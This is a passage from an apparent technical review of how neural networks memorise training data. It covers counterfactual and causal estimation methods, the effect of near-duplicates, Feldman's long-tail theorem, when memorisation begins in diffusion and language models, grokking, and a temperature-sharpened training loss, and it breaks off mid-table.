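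#### Continuing from a saved model

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, start from a checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model) from the Pythia family. They continue its training twice on the same data, but in one run they replace a few sequences at regular intervals with passages from web pages published after Pythia's data were collected. The two models share all their training up to the checkpoint, so they differ much less than two models trained from different starting weights. The results apply only to text introduced at that stage of training.

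A model with 160 million weights that was trained without the passages still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that a model of the same size had memorised when trained with them. So even when a model recites a passage it has trained on, many of the tokens may come from its general ability to predict text.

Huang and colleagues also examined claims that models can memorise a passage after training on it once. With 128 examples per training step, a model with 6.9 billion weights could repeat, at its peak, an average of only about 12 tokens from a passage inserted once. Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step, which further weakens the effect of each one. Huang and colleagues also examined rare sequences that the original model seemed to have memorised. Just over half were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, and others were number series or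 slight variants of more common texts. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the sequence could already produce it.

This need not conflict with the effect of a single copy in *Hubble*, because the two studies measured different things. One copy can make the right answer slightly more likely than the other answers without enabling the model to recite the text.

#### Using a single training run

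Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, need no new training at all. They take a model whose developers have published its checkpoints and the order of its data, and apply difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It compares the improvement on a batch of training texts with the improvement on held-out texts over the same period:

effect = (batch after − batch before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

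Suppose the average log-probability of a batch is −100 just before the model trains on it and −90 at a later checkpoint, while the average for held-out texts rises from −102 to −97. The batch has gained 10 and the held-out texts 5, so the effect of training on the batch is 5. Comparing the two sets only at the later checkpoint would give 7, because the batch was already easier to predict before the model trained on it.

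The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on both sets. This could fail if a batch contained a lot of code and the model was improving faster on code than on other text. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Even when both assumptions hold, the result is an average over the batch, so the model could strongly memorise a single phone number while the average barely changes.

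Lesci and colleagues found that larger Pythia models memorised more and retained what they memorised for longer. The smallest, with 70 million weights, showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many earlier batches was no longer detectable, while the most recent batches had the strongest effect. The separate *Hubble* runs, which confined randomly chosen texts to set phases of training, showed a similar recency effect, so the effect probably does not depend on the assumption of equal improvement.

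| Design | New training | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Hundreds or thousands of models | Effect of each example, averaged over runs | Enough models with and without each example |
| Two halves | Two models | The same, but very noisily for a single text | Identical training on both halves |
| Random insertion | One model, or two to study unseen questions | Average effect of a given number of copies | Inserted texts do not affect one another |
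| Continued training | Two shorter runs | Effect of new text from one checkpoint onwards | The text is not already in the data |
| Difference-in-differences | None | Average effect of a batch on one existing model | Equal improvement without training on the batch |

### When "without" is not really without

Near-duplicates undermine most of these comparisons. Suppose a news report appears in eleven slightly different versions and each model trains on a random quarter of the data. Of the models not trained on a given version, about 94% train on at least one of the other ten. These models can predict the missing version well, so its counterfactual memorisation is low even if all of them can reproduce the report. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that, among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates in their news collection, counterfactual memorisation fell as the number of near-duplicates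 rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Extraction rates, by contrast, usually rise with the number of copies. The low score correctly measures what one document contributed, but it doesn't show whether the model has stored the text.

Memorisation can be mistaken for generalisation if copies of training texts in the held-out set are counted as unseen. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues also measured how much training on one document improves predictions on another. One Reuters report had a counterfactual memorisation of 0.378, and the held-out set contained an identical copy from almost the same web address. Training on the report improved predictions on the copy by the same amount.

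An experimenter therefore has to decide what to remove. Tiwari and colleagues deleted only the exact passages before retraining their models. They kept other sentences with the same endings, because they wanted to measure memory for the passages and not for common phrases such as "United States of America". Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how much this choice matters. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights and gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases, it reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. They deleted these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

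When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact matches, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. They searched the data for texts similar to a random selection of these and found near-duplicates of every one. They then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of text that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. With this filter, the model still completed about 1% of the sequences, and a larger share of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Most of the 40% was therefore due to similar text that remained in the data, and only a small part to patterns the model could continue without having seen the sequence. The 60% that the new model no longer completed may overstate the effect of deletion, because two models trained on identical data would probably not complete all the same sequences either.

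*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-match version with 1,000 sequences and OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Many of the texts the model could complete were boilerplate, such as software licences. These texts exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting exact matches is likely to leave other versions in the training data.

Liu and colleagues also constructed an extreme case from a recent text that a model could not have seen. They made up to 2,000 corrupted copies, replacing tokens at different positions in each, so that no copy contained a long stretch of the original. After fine-tuning on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion weights reproduced the original word for word. A search of the training data for the text would have found nothing, although the data contained all the information needed to reconstruct it.

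Liu and colleagues suggest deciding what counts as training data by treating a group of similar texts as a single unit, so that a comparison would include or exclude the whole group. Someone still has to decide how similar the texts in a group must be. A loose filter leaves copies in the data, while a strict one also deletes ordinary text from which the model would have learned general patterns, so the two models differ in more than the example under study.

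## Whether good generalisation requires memorisation

Comparing models trained with and without an example can show that a network memorised it, but not whether memorising it helped the network with anything else. Networks that fit every training label, including wrong ones, can still generalise well, so memorisation is compatible with good generalisation, but this doesn't show that it is necessary. Feldman points out that for the problems in which theorists have proved that fitting every label does no harm, methods that don't fit every label do as well or better. To show that memorisation is necessary, one has to show that any method that memorises less does worse on unseen examples.

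### The long-tail argument

Feldman starts from the variety within a class. Pictures of birds include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination forms a subpopulation of similar images. A few subpopulations are common, and a great many are rare. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A training set drawn from such data contains many singletons, examples that are the only representative of their subpopulation.
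2. The other examples are often a poor guide to a singleton's label, so a learner can fit the label only by memorising it.
3. A learner that fits the singleton will tend to give the same label to unseen members of its subpopulation.
4. With *n* training examples, this is worthwhile if the subpopulation makes up roughly 1/*n* of the data. If the subpopulation is far rarer, its members almost never turn up again.
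5. A single example doesn't reveal how common its subpopulation is. To get the benefit of the useful singletons, the learner has to memorise the useless ones too.

Suppose 10,000 training examples are drawn from a distribution in which 1,000 subpopulations each have probability 1/10,000. The probability that a given subpopulation appears exactly once is 10,000 × (1/10,000) × (1 − 1/10,000)^9,999, or about 0.368, so about 368 of the 1,000 do. About as many never appear, and no learner can do better than guess on those. A learner that gets every singleton subpopulation wrong has a test accuracy about 3.7 percentage points (368/10,000) lower than one that gets them all right.

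Suppose another tenth of the data is spread over ten million subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 100 million. They add about 1,000 singletons to the training set, and memorising them all would raise test accuracy by only 0.001 points. The training set now contains 1,368 singletons, and the learner cannot tell which 368 matter. If it memorises a random half, its test accuracy is about 1.8 points lower than if it memorises them all.

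Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that a learner fails to fit:

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ*₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

Here *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. If *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over subpopulations,

*τ*₁ = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)] ÷ E[*α*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)]

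In the example, *τ*₁ is about 0.27/10,000, and multiplying it by the 1,368 singletons gives the same 3.7 points. Feldman's more realistic case has 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are then singletons, and each one the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten classes, the best achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 points higher.

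The extra error from not memorising comes almost entirely from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n*. Feldman also proves that if every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than this, a learner can ignore all the singletons, however many there are, with almost no increase in error. A dataset can therefore contain many atypical examples without making memorisation necessary.

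### What the theorem assumes

The learner in the theorem is given the overall distribution of subpopulation frequencies, but not the frequency of any particular subpopulation. The theorem also assumes that frequencies are independent of labels and that all members of a subpopulation share one label. A learner that could identify which singletons were outliers could avoid memorising them without losing accuracy.

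The theorem allows for wrong labels. Memorising a singleton's label still helps generalisation if that label is more likely to be correct than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the gap in probability between it and the next most likely label narrows. If a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many correctly labelled members, the learner can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one may harm generalisation.

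For data such as photographs, where no two examples are identical, the result also requires what Feldman calls subpopulation coupling, meaning that the learner's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on unseen members of the same subpopulation. Without coupling, a classifier could fail to fit training examples and be just as accurate on new ones. For example, changing a trained classifier's answers only on the exact training images would leave its accuracy on new images the same. An intervention that lowers recall of training examples should therefore reduce accuracy on new examples only if it also changes how the network treats similar unseen examples.

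### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real images, using memorisation scores they had estimated from random subsets. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, but the random removal still caused a loss about three-quarters as large.

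*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found something similar for text. It scored examples with influence functions, which approximate, without retraining, the effect of removing an example. Removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that single memorised examples should greatly improve accuracy on particular unseen ones. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training raised the probability of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, but only 35 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images,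 of which 774 depended this strongly on just one training image.

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images from the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall. This matches the theory's prediction that removing a rare example mainly lowers accuracy on the few unseen examples that resemble it.

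The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because Feldman and Zhang selected the training images by their effect on the same test images they used to measure it. A fresh test set would contain fewer images similar to these and some similar to other rare training images, so the loss on it would probably be smaller. The search also misses useful examples. About 18,000 CIFAR-100 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and most did not strongly influence any test image. Some are mislabelled or ambiguous, but others may have had no similar images in the test set. A subpopulation that makes up 1/50,000 of the data has only about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images.

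### Disputes over the size of the benefit

Near-copies of training images in the test set inflate the estimates, because memorisation then looks like generalisation. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, although more than 80% of the influences they found were weaker. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) checked for this effect with ciFAIR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 in which new images replace the duplicated test images. Suppressing memorisation during training did less harm on ciFAIR-100 than on the original, so part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100 comes from duplicates.

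Researchers also disagree about which examples matter. Dziugaite and colleagues scored training examples using statistics from early in training, and found that leaving out a small set of the highest-scoring examples gave better accuracy than training on everything. In another test, they gave 10% of the examples random wrong labels. The network fitted these labels perfectly, and removing the high-scoring examples improved generalisation.

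This result need not contradict Feldman and Zhang's, because the two groups removed different examples. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) compared several early-training scores with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values on CIFAR-100 and found no correlation. The theory also doesn't predict a benefit from memorising random wrong labels, because most of them fall on images whose true label the network could infer from other images. The results do cast some doubt on the assumption that a learner can't tell useful rare examples from useless ones. *SoK* (2023) makes the same assumption and notes that both kinds have high memorisation scores. If an early-training score could reliably separate them, a learner could keep the benefit of memorisation while memorising much less.

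The dropout experiment by Arpit and colleagues is not a counterexample to the theory, although it seems to be a more direct one, since it reduced a network's ability to fit random labels while accuracy on real data held up. Feldman replies that nearly all the regularised networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%. The gap of more than 20 points means that they were still memorising many real labels. Only two of the methods, both of which corrupted the input images, left the networks slightly short of a perfect fit. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

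Removing examples is also an imperfect substitute for stopping a network from memorising them. It takes away everything the network could have learned from the images, including features they share with others, and the network still memorises some of the examples that remain. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that removing the most extreme outliers turns previously unremarkable examples into outliers, and that duplicates do not explain the effect. The loss of 3.4 points on ImageNet could therefore overstate the effect of suppressing memorisation, because the network loses everything else it could have learned from the images, or understate it, because the network memorises other images instead.

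### Storing irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) ask in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* whether a learner may also have to store the content of its examples, including parts irrelevant to the task.

In one of their tasks, every example is a string of *d* bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a few positions, and the remaining bits are random. The learner has to name the cluster a new string comes from. With many examples from a cluster, the learner can see which positions always agree and discard the rest. With only one example, any position might be a fixed one, so discarding bits risks losing those that identify the cluster. The best strategy is then to keep nearly the whole string and compare new strings with it.

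Brown and colleagues prove that for tasks of this kind, any learner with close to the best achievable accuracy must produce a model that holds a constant fraction of the *nd* bits in the training data. Formally,

I(*X*; *M* | *P*) = Ω(*nd*)

where *X* is the training set, *M* the model and *P* the true distribution of the data. The left side measures how much the model would reveal about the training set to someone who already knew the true distribution. It therefore counts only details peculiar to the sample, such as the random bits. The result holds for every learning method, not just neural networks.

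Their second task resembles language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string, and each example contains the beginning of that string, possibly with errors, and the bit that follows. The learner has to predict the next bit of a new example but can't know in advance where that example will stop, so it may need any bit it has seen. For strings of 1,000 bits without errors, an example contains about 500 bits on average. By their bound, a learner within one percentage point of the best accuracy on a single such example has to store more than 400 of those bits.

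The theorem alone doesn't mean that anyone could extract the information. But in experiments with synthetic cluster data, Brown and colleagues recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons using only queries to trained classifiers.

More data removes the need to memorise. With *N* equally common clusters and *N* examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. Once the number of examples reaches the order of *N* log *N*, there are probably no singletons, and a much smaller model can perform well. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a related result by Attias and others for a broad class of optimisation problems. When the data have many dimensions relative to the number of examples, an accurate learner must reveal which examples it trained on, but with enough examples it can avoid this.

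The proofs treat subpopulations as independent, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a large simplification for images or language. A real language model can learn from other texts which parts of a document are likely to matter. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold as long as the learner can't separate relevant from irrelevant details. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

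### Labels and verbatim text

Memorising an example's label requires much less information than storing the whole example. A label from 100 classes takes less than 7 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR image takes about 24,600. To apply a memorised label to similar images, the network also needs some record of what the example looks like, but this record can be much smaller than the image. Feldman's theorem and the ImageNet experiment therefore give no reason to think that a classifier must be able to reproduce its training images.

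We can conclude even less from these theorems about whether a language model must recite its training texts. Wei and colleagues list a definition, from Carlini and colleagues, that counts memorisation as unintended only when the data are irrelevant to the task and do not improve accuracy. The theorem of Brown and colleagues complicates this definition, because a learner may have to keep irrelevant details when it can't tell which details are relevant. But in their next-bit task, storing strings helps because new examples continue the same strings. This fits a famous quotation or a standard licence better than a private phone number that will never appear in another document. Neither theorem predicts that forgetting such a number would make the model worse on unseen text.

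### When suppression should cost accuracy

For an experimenter who plans to suppress memorisation during training, the theory gives predictions that depend on the data:

| Training and test data | Predicted effect of suppression on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many correctly labelled singletons from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* | A loss, mostly on rare kinds of test example |
| Singletons only from far rarer subpopulations | Almost none |
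| Many examples of every subpopulation | Little or none |
| Wrong labels in well-represented subpopulations | Possibly a gain |
| Isolated random strings, such as canaries | None |
| Near-duplicates of training examples in the test set | A loss that exaggerates the harm to generalisation |

These predictions assume that the method limits memorisation without also slowing the learning of common patterns. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the model, but it also adds noise to learning in general. Feldman cites results in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a more varied set of photographed house numbers. The larger drop on the more varied set fits the prediction, but because of the added noise, the long tail may account for only part of the loss.

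Average accuracy can also hide a larger loss for a smaller group. In one of Feldman's calculations, two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, but one group supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Limiting every memorisation score to 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points for the larger group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. Because the larger group also makes up five-sixths of the test data, the average loss is about 1.8 points. An experiment that finds a small average loss therefore needs to report results separately for rare and common kinds of example before it can count as evidence that memorisation was unnecessary.

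## When memorisation begins during training

The simplest way to limit memorisation is to stop training before the network starts to memorise. This needs no change to the data or the network, but it works only if the network learns the general patterns first. Arpit and colleagues found that classifiers learn simple patterns before noise. The order matters even more for models that generate images or text, because they can reproduce their training examples outright.

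### Two time scales in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, it receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For a finite training set, the solution with the lowest possible training loss is known. Leaving aside a rescaling, its best guess at the original behind a noisy image *u* is a weighted average of the training images, in which image *x*ₖ has a weight proportional to

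exp(−‖*u* − *x*ₖ‖² ÷ 2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the noise level. When *σ* is small, nearly all the weight falls on the nearest training image, so a model that reached this minimum would produce only copies. A diffusion model can generate new images only if training falls short of it.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long memorisation takes to begin. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities and generated 10,000 images at intervals during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second-nearest. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images.

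The quality of generated images levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. The model began copying training images after about 300*n* steps, where *n* is the number of training images. This is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. These figures imply that the two times coincide at roughly 330 images, and that with fewer, no stopping point gives images that are both good and new. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by the same factor.

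Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still began later with larger datasets, so the delay does not occur only because a model with more data sees each image less often. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) explains the delay for a simplified class of models. In a dataset of *n* images, each image contributes only 1/*n* of the training loss, so its individual details have less influence on the model as the dataset grows, while the influence of shared patterns stays the same.

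The same proportional delay appeared in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in diffusion models of text. A model trained on 16,384 photographs and stopped when memorisation began produced no detectable copies of them. This is the clearest case of timing separating generalisation from memorisation, although it depends on having enough data.

Favero and colleagues examined that condition using strings from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols over several levels. They wrote the rules themselves, so they could check whether a generated string was valid as well as whether it copied a training string. One three-level grammar took about 4,096 training strings to learn. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced valid new strings well before it began copying, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying.

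The model was trained on a five-level grammar with about a tenth of the data needed. It learned the lower levels, but its errors at the two deepest levels fell only when it began copying. Someone who tracked only validity would have mistaken this drop for late generalisation. Stopping training earlier would have avoided the copies, but the model would have produced strings that were correct in their small parts but wrong as a whole.

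### When the test loss misleads

Developers usually stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, show that this can be too late. They trained models on two separate sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from the same random noise. At first the models' outputs grew more alike, as expected if the models were learning what the two sets had in common. The outputs then began to diverge while the held-out loss was still falling, although almost none met the criterion for a copy of a training image.

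In a second experiment, Garnier-Brun and colleagues confirmed that the models were drifting towards their own training data. They corrupted strings from an artificial grammar and had a model restore them. At the point of lowest test loss, the model recovered training strings more often than unseen ones, while at an earlier checkpoint it did equally well on both. The drift became negligible when they increased the training set from 12,000 strings to 70,000. Favero and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2,048 faces per model, and the models' outputs stayed nearly identical until the training and test losses separated. It is therefore unclear how early the drift usually begins.

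Copies can also appear long after the test loss starts to rise. Bonnaire and colleagues observed a consistent lag between the two. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, proved that the lag can be very long in a simplified model of wide networks with about as many training examples as dimensions. The network drives its training loss almost to zero by making sharp local adjustments around each training example. Generation almost never passes close enough to an example for these adjustments to affect the output, so the outputs aren't copies. They aren't good new samples either, because by then the network has lost the correlations it had learned from the data. A rising test loss therefore means that generalisation is getting worse, but not necessarily that the model has begun to reproduce its training set.

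### Delaying the onset

Bonnaire and colleagues traced both time scales to a single matrix in a network with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. Training moves the weights along many directions, each at its own rate *λ*, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix. After time *t*, the network has covered a share 1 − e^(−*λt*) of the distance along each direction. Shared patterns lie along directions with high rates, while the details of individual examples lie along directions with low rates. With rates of 1 and 0.001, for instance, the network has learned 99% of the shared pattern and 0.5% of the details by *t* = 5, and 63% of the details by *t* = 1,000.

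If slow directions cause the delay, an optimiser that speeds them up should bring memorisation forward. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Controlling Polar Exposure to Delay Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested this with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of its steps across directions. They also designed a method, quality-gated de-whitening (QGD), that uses Muon until the images reach a set quality and then gradually returns to ordinary momentum updates, faster if copies start to appear. These are their averages over five runs on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images:

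| Training method | Steps to reach set quality | Steps until 5% of outputs are copies | FID at 60,000 steps | Copies at 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 16,000 | Not reached by 200,000 | 85.4 | 1.26% |
| Muon | 8,000 | 28,000 | 81.3 | 16.10% |
| QGD | 8,000 | 174,400 | 77.8 | 3.88% |

Muon made copying start earlier, as the theory predicts. The interval between reaching good image quality and starting to copy was 8.32 times as long with QGD as with Muon. QGD also produced better images and 75.9% fewer copies than Muon at 60,000 steps. Compared with stochastic gradient descent, QGD produced better images but more copies. Switching away from Muon all at once reduced copying to 2.47%, with an FID of 81.5. The choice of optimiser can lengthen the useful interval considerably, but some trade-off between quality and copying remains. The test was small, and all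 these FID values indicate fairly poor images.

### Grokking

Some networks memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97, with some entries held out. In one run, the network fitted its training entries in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to reach similar accuracy on the held-out ones. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. Anyone who had ended training when held-out performance stopped improving would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

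Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the delay in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. The trained network represents each number as an angle at a few frequencies and adds two numbers by combining rotations, using identities such as

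cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" tracked how a network learned a general method for modular addition. It removed the key frequencies used by that method from the network's output and measured the loss on training examples. Removing them increased the loss by a growing amount long before held-out accuracy improved, so the network was gradually building the general method while it still relied on memorised answers. Weight decay then shrank the memorised part, and held-out accuracy rose sharply.

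In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) examine why a general solution replaces memorisation. Weight decay favours whichever solution produces confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples, so weight decay favours the rule once the dataset is large enough. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed it.

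This is good evidence for two distinct mechanisms in one network, but it comes from small mathematical tasks in which a single rule gives every answer. No such rule exists for a phone number or a line of a novel, so longer training would not replace memorisation of these with a general solution.

### Language models

A large language model may be trained on most of its texts only once or a few times, at different points in training, so memorisation has no single starting point. In an early study of the process, *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 13 billion weights and measured the share of training tokens that matched the model's top prediction. Larger models reached a given share after fewer passes through the data and could memorise more before validation loss began to rise. They also forgot less later on.

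Their measure doesn't discount predictable tokens, so it overstates memorisation. But experiments that control for this better support the general point, showing that language models can learn repeated stories word for word while validation loss is still falling.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) avoids the measurement problem by using an artificial grammar with two million equally likely strings. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised none of the training data needs 20.93 bits to encode each string. If a model needs fewer bits for the training strings, the difference must come from memorisation.

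Three small transformers were trained on half of the strings. At first, the loss on seen and unseen strings fell together towards 20.93 bits per string. The smallest model stayed close to that level. In the two larger models, the loss on seen strings later dropped below it while the loss on unseen strings rose, most strongly in the largest model. Because the training set contained half of all valid strings, memorising all of it could lower the loss by only one further bit per string, so the largest model lost a lot of generalisation for a small gain.

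Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott present this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' view that models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed individual models over time. The grammar is also far more regular than ordinary text, and the models were trained on it for many passes without weight decay or dropout.

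Checkpoints can still help forecast memorisation. Biderman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's intermediate checkpoints predicted its final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. A developer could use such a forecast to change the remaining training data instead of stopping the run.

### Why timing does not reveal the mechanism

Two abilities that appear at different times during training do not necessarily have different mechanisms. In the simplified network studied by Bonnaire and colleagues, generalisation and memorisation begin at very different times, yet both come from training one layer of weights on one loss. The directions the network learns quickly and slowly are combinations of weights, and they need not correspond to separate groups of neurons.

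In another experiment, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott found signs that late memorisation can damage a general pattern the network learned earlier. They trained transformers on sequences in which every word from one category was followed by a word from a second. Early in training, the largest model applied this rule even to an artificial word made by averaging the internal representations of all the words in the first category. Much later, after those representations had changed, it no longer did, although it still applied the rule fairly well to real words.

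Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one is confounded by everything the model learned in between. The late checkpoint may recall more training examples, but it may also have learned more rare patterns. In the grokking experiments, the evidence for a distinct general method came from removing the frequencies it used and measuring how much worse the model performed. The delay before generalisation could not have shown this on its own.

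### One stopping point, many examples

Even when early stopping works on average, a model memorises some examples earlier than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 unique strings from an artificial grammar and recorded when the models first generated each string. Strings made of common parts appeared first, as did faces with common attributes in a set of 10,000 photographs. Before any whole string appeared, the models were already producing too many fragments from the training data, so a test for complete copies would have detected the onset of memorisation late.

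Repetition should widen these differences. In the explanation by Favero and colleagues, an image is slow to memorise because it contributes only 1/*n* of the loss. An image that appears *c* times contributes *c*/*n*, so by the same reasoning a model should memorise it about *c* times sooner. Suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs includes 100 copies of one of them. Based on the figures from Bonnaire and colleagues, the model would start copying the unique photographs after about 3 million steps, but the repeated one after about 30,000, well before image quality levels off at 100,000. Any model trained long enough to produce good images would therefore also reproduce the repeated photograph.

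This calculation extends the theory beyond what the experiments tested, so the exact factor may differ. The usual copy test would also miss reproductions of duplicated images. If a photograph appears twice in the training set, any reproduction of it is equally far from its nearest and second-nearest training images, so the test never counts it as a copy. An experimenter has to remove duplicates from the comparison set first, and then report the onset of memorisation separately for each number of repetitions.

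## Raising memorisation pressure during training

An experimenter can train several copies of a model on the same data for the same number of steps, varying only how strongly the training makes them fit that data, instead of comparing checkpoints from different stages of training. Memorisation pressure is one such change, intended to make a model store its training examples more strongly than ordinary training does. The term describes what the experimenter does, so the experimenter still has to measure whether the model memorised more and whether anything else about it changed.

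Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, control memorisation pressure with a single number, *α*. They report that raising *α* makes language models more accurate on questions they trained on but hardly changes their accuracy on other questions. Taken at face value, this result separates memorisation from generalisation in the models' behaviour. However, some of the reported figures conflict with each other, and the models changed in ways beyond recall.

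### A loss with two temperatures

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the usual temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.1, the logits become 10 and 0, and the leading token gets 99.995%. Developers mostly adjust temperature when a finished model generates text, but Zhang and Emami use it in training:

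loss = (1 − *α*) × standard loss + *α* × sharpened loss

Both parts are the cross-entropy on the same tokens. The standard loss uses a temperature of 1 and the sharpened loss a temperature *τ*, which is 0.1 in the main experiments. With *α* = 0 this is ordinary training, and with *α* = 1 only the sharpened loss remains. The gradient for the logit of token *i* is

(1 − *α*)(*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) + (*α* ÷ *τ*)(*q*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)

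where *p*ᵢ is the token's ordinary probability, *q*ᵢ is its probability at temperature *τ*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the correct token's logit rises and the others fall. Because of the division by *τ*, the sharpened part can be up to ten times as large as the standard part.

This loss applies equally to ordinary text and to the inserted test questions that the model is supposed to memorise. In the experiments, the model sees the inserted questions many times, unlike the ordinary text.

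### The experiment and its results

Zhang and Emami tested six models, from DistilGPT2 (82 million weights) to one they call OPT-27B, on five benchmarks: ARC and OpenBookQA (school science), PIQA (physical common sense), COPA (causes and effects) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). For each benchmark, they added 50 questions with their answers to the training data and kept 950 out.

The other training text came from a pool of 10 to 20 billion tokens of web pages, books and encyclopaedias, but each run used only a small sample of it. A run lasted 449 steps, each using eight sequences from the pool and eight from the inserted questions. Each model was trained at six values of *α* from 0 to 1, with three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in a run), and all other settings stayed the same.

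To summarise the effect on seen questions, they fitted a line to accuracy as *α* increased. All 30 slopes, one for each combination of model and benchmark, were positive. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, where a slope of 0.38 means a gain of 38 percentage points between *α* = 0 and *α* = 1. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights:

| Measure | *α* = 0 | *α* = 1 |
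|---|---|---|
| Loss on seen questions | 2.41 | 1.74 |
| Loss on unseen questions | 2.58 | 2.56 |
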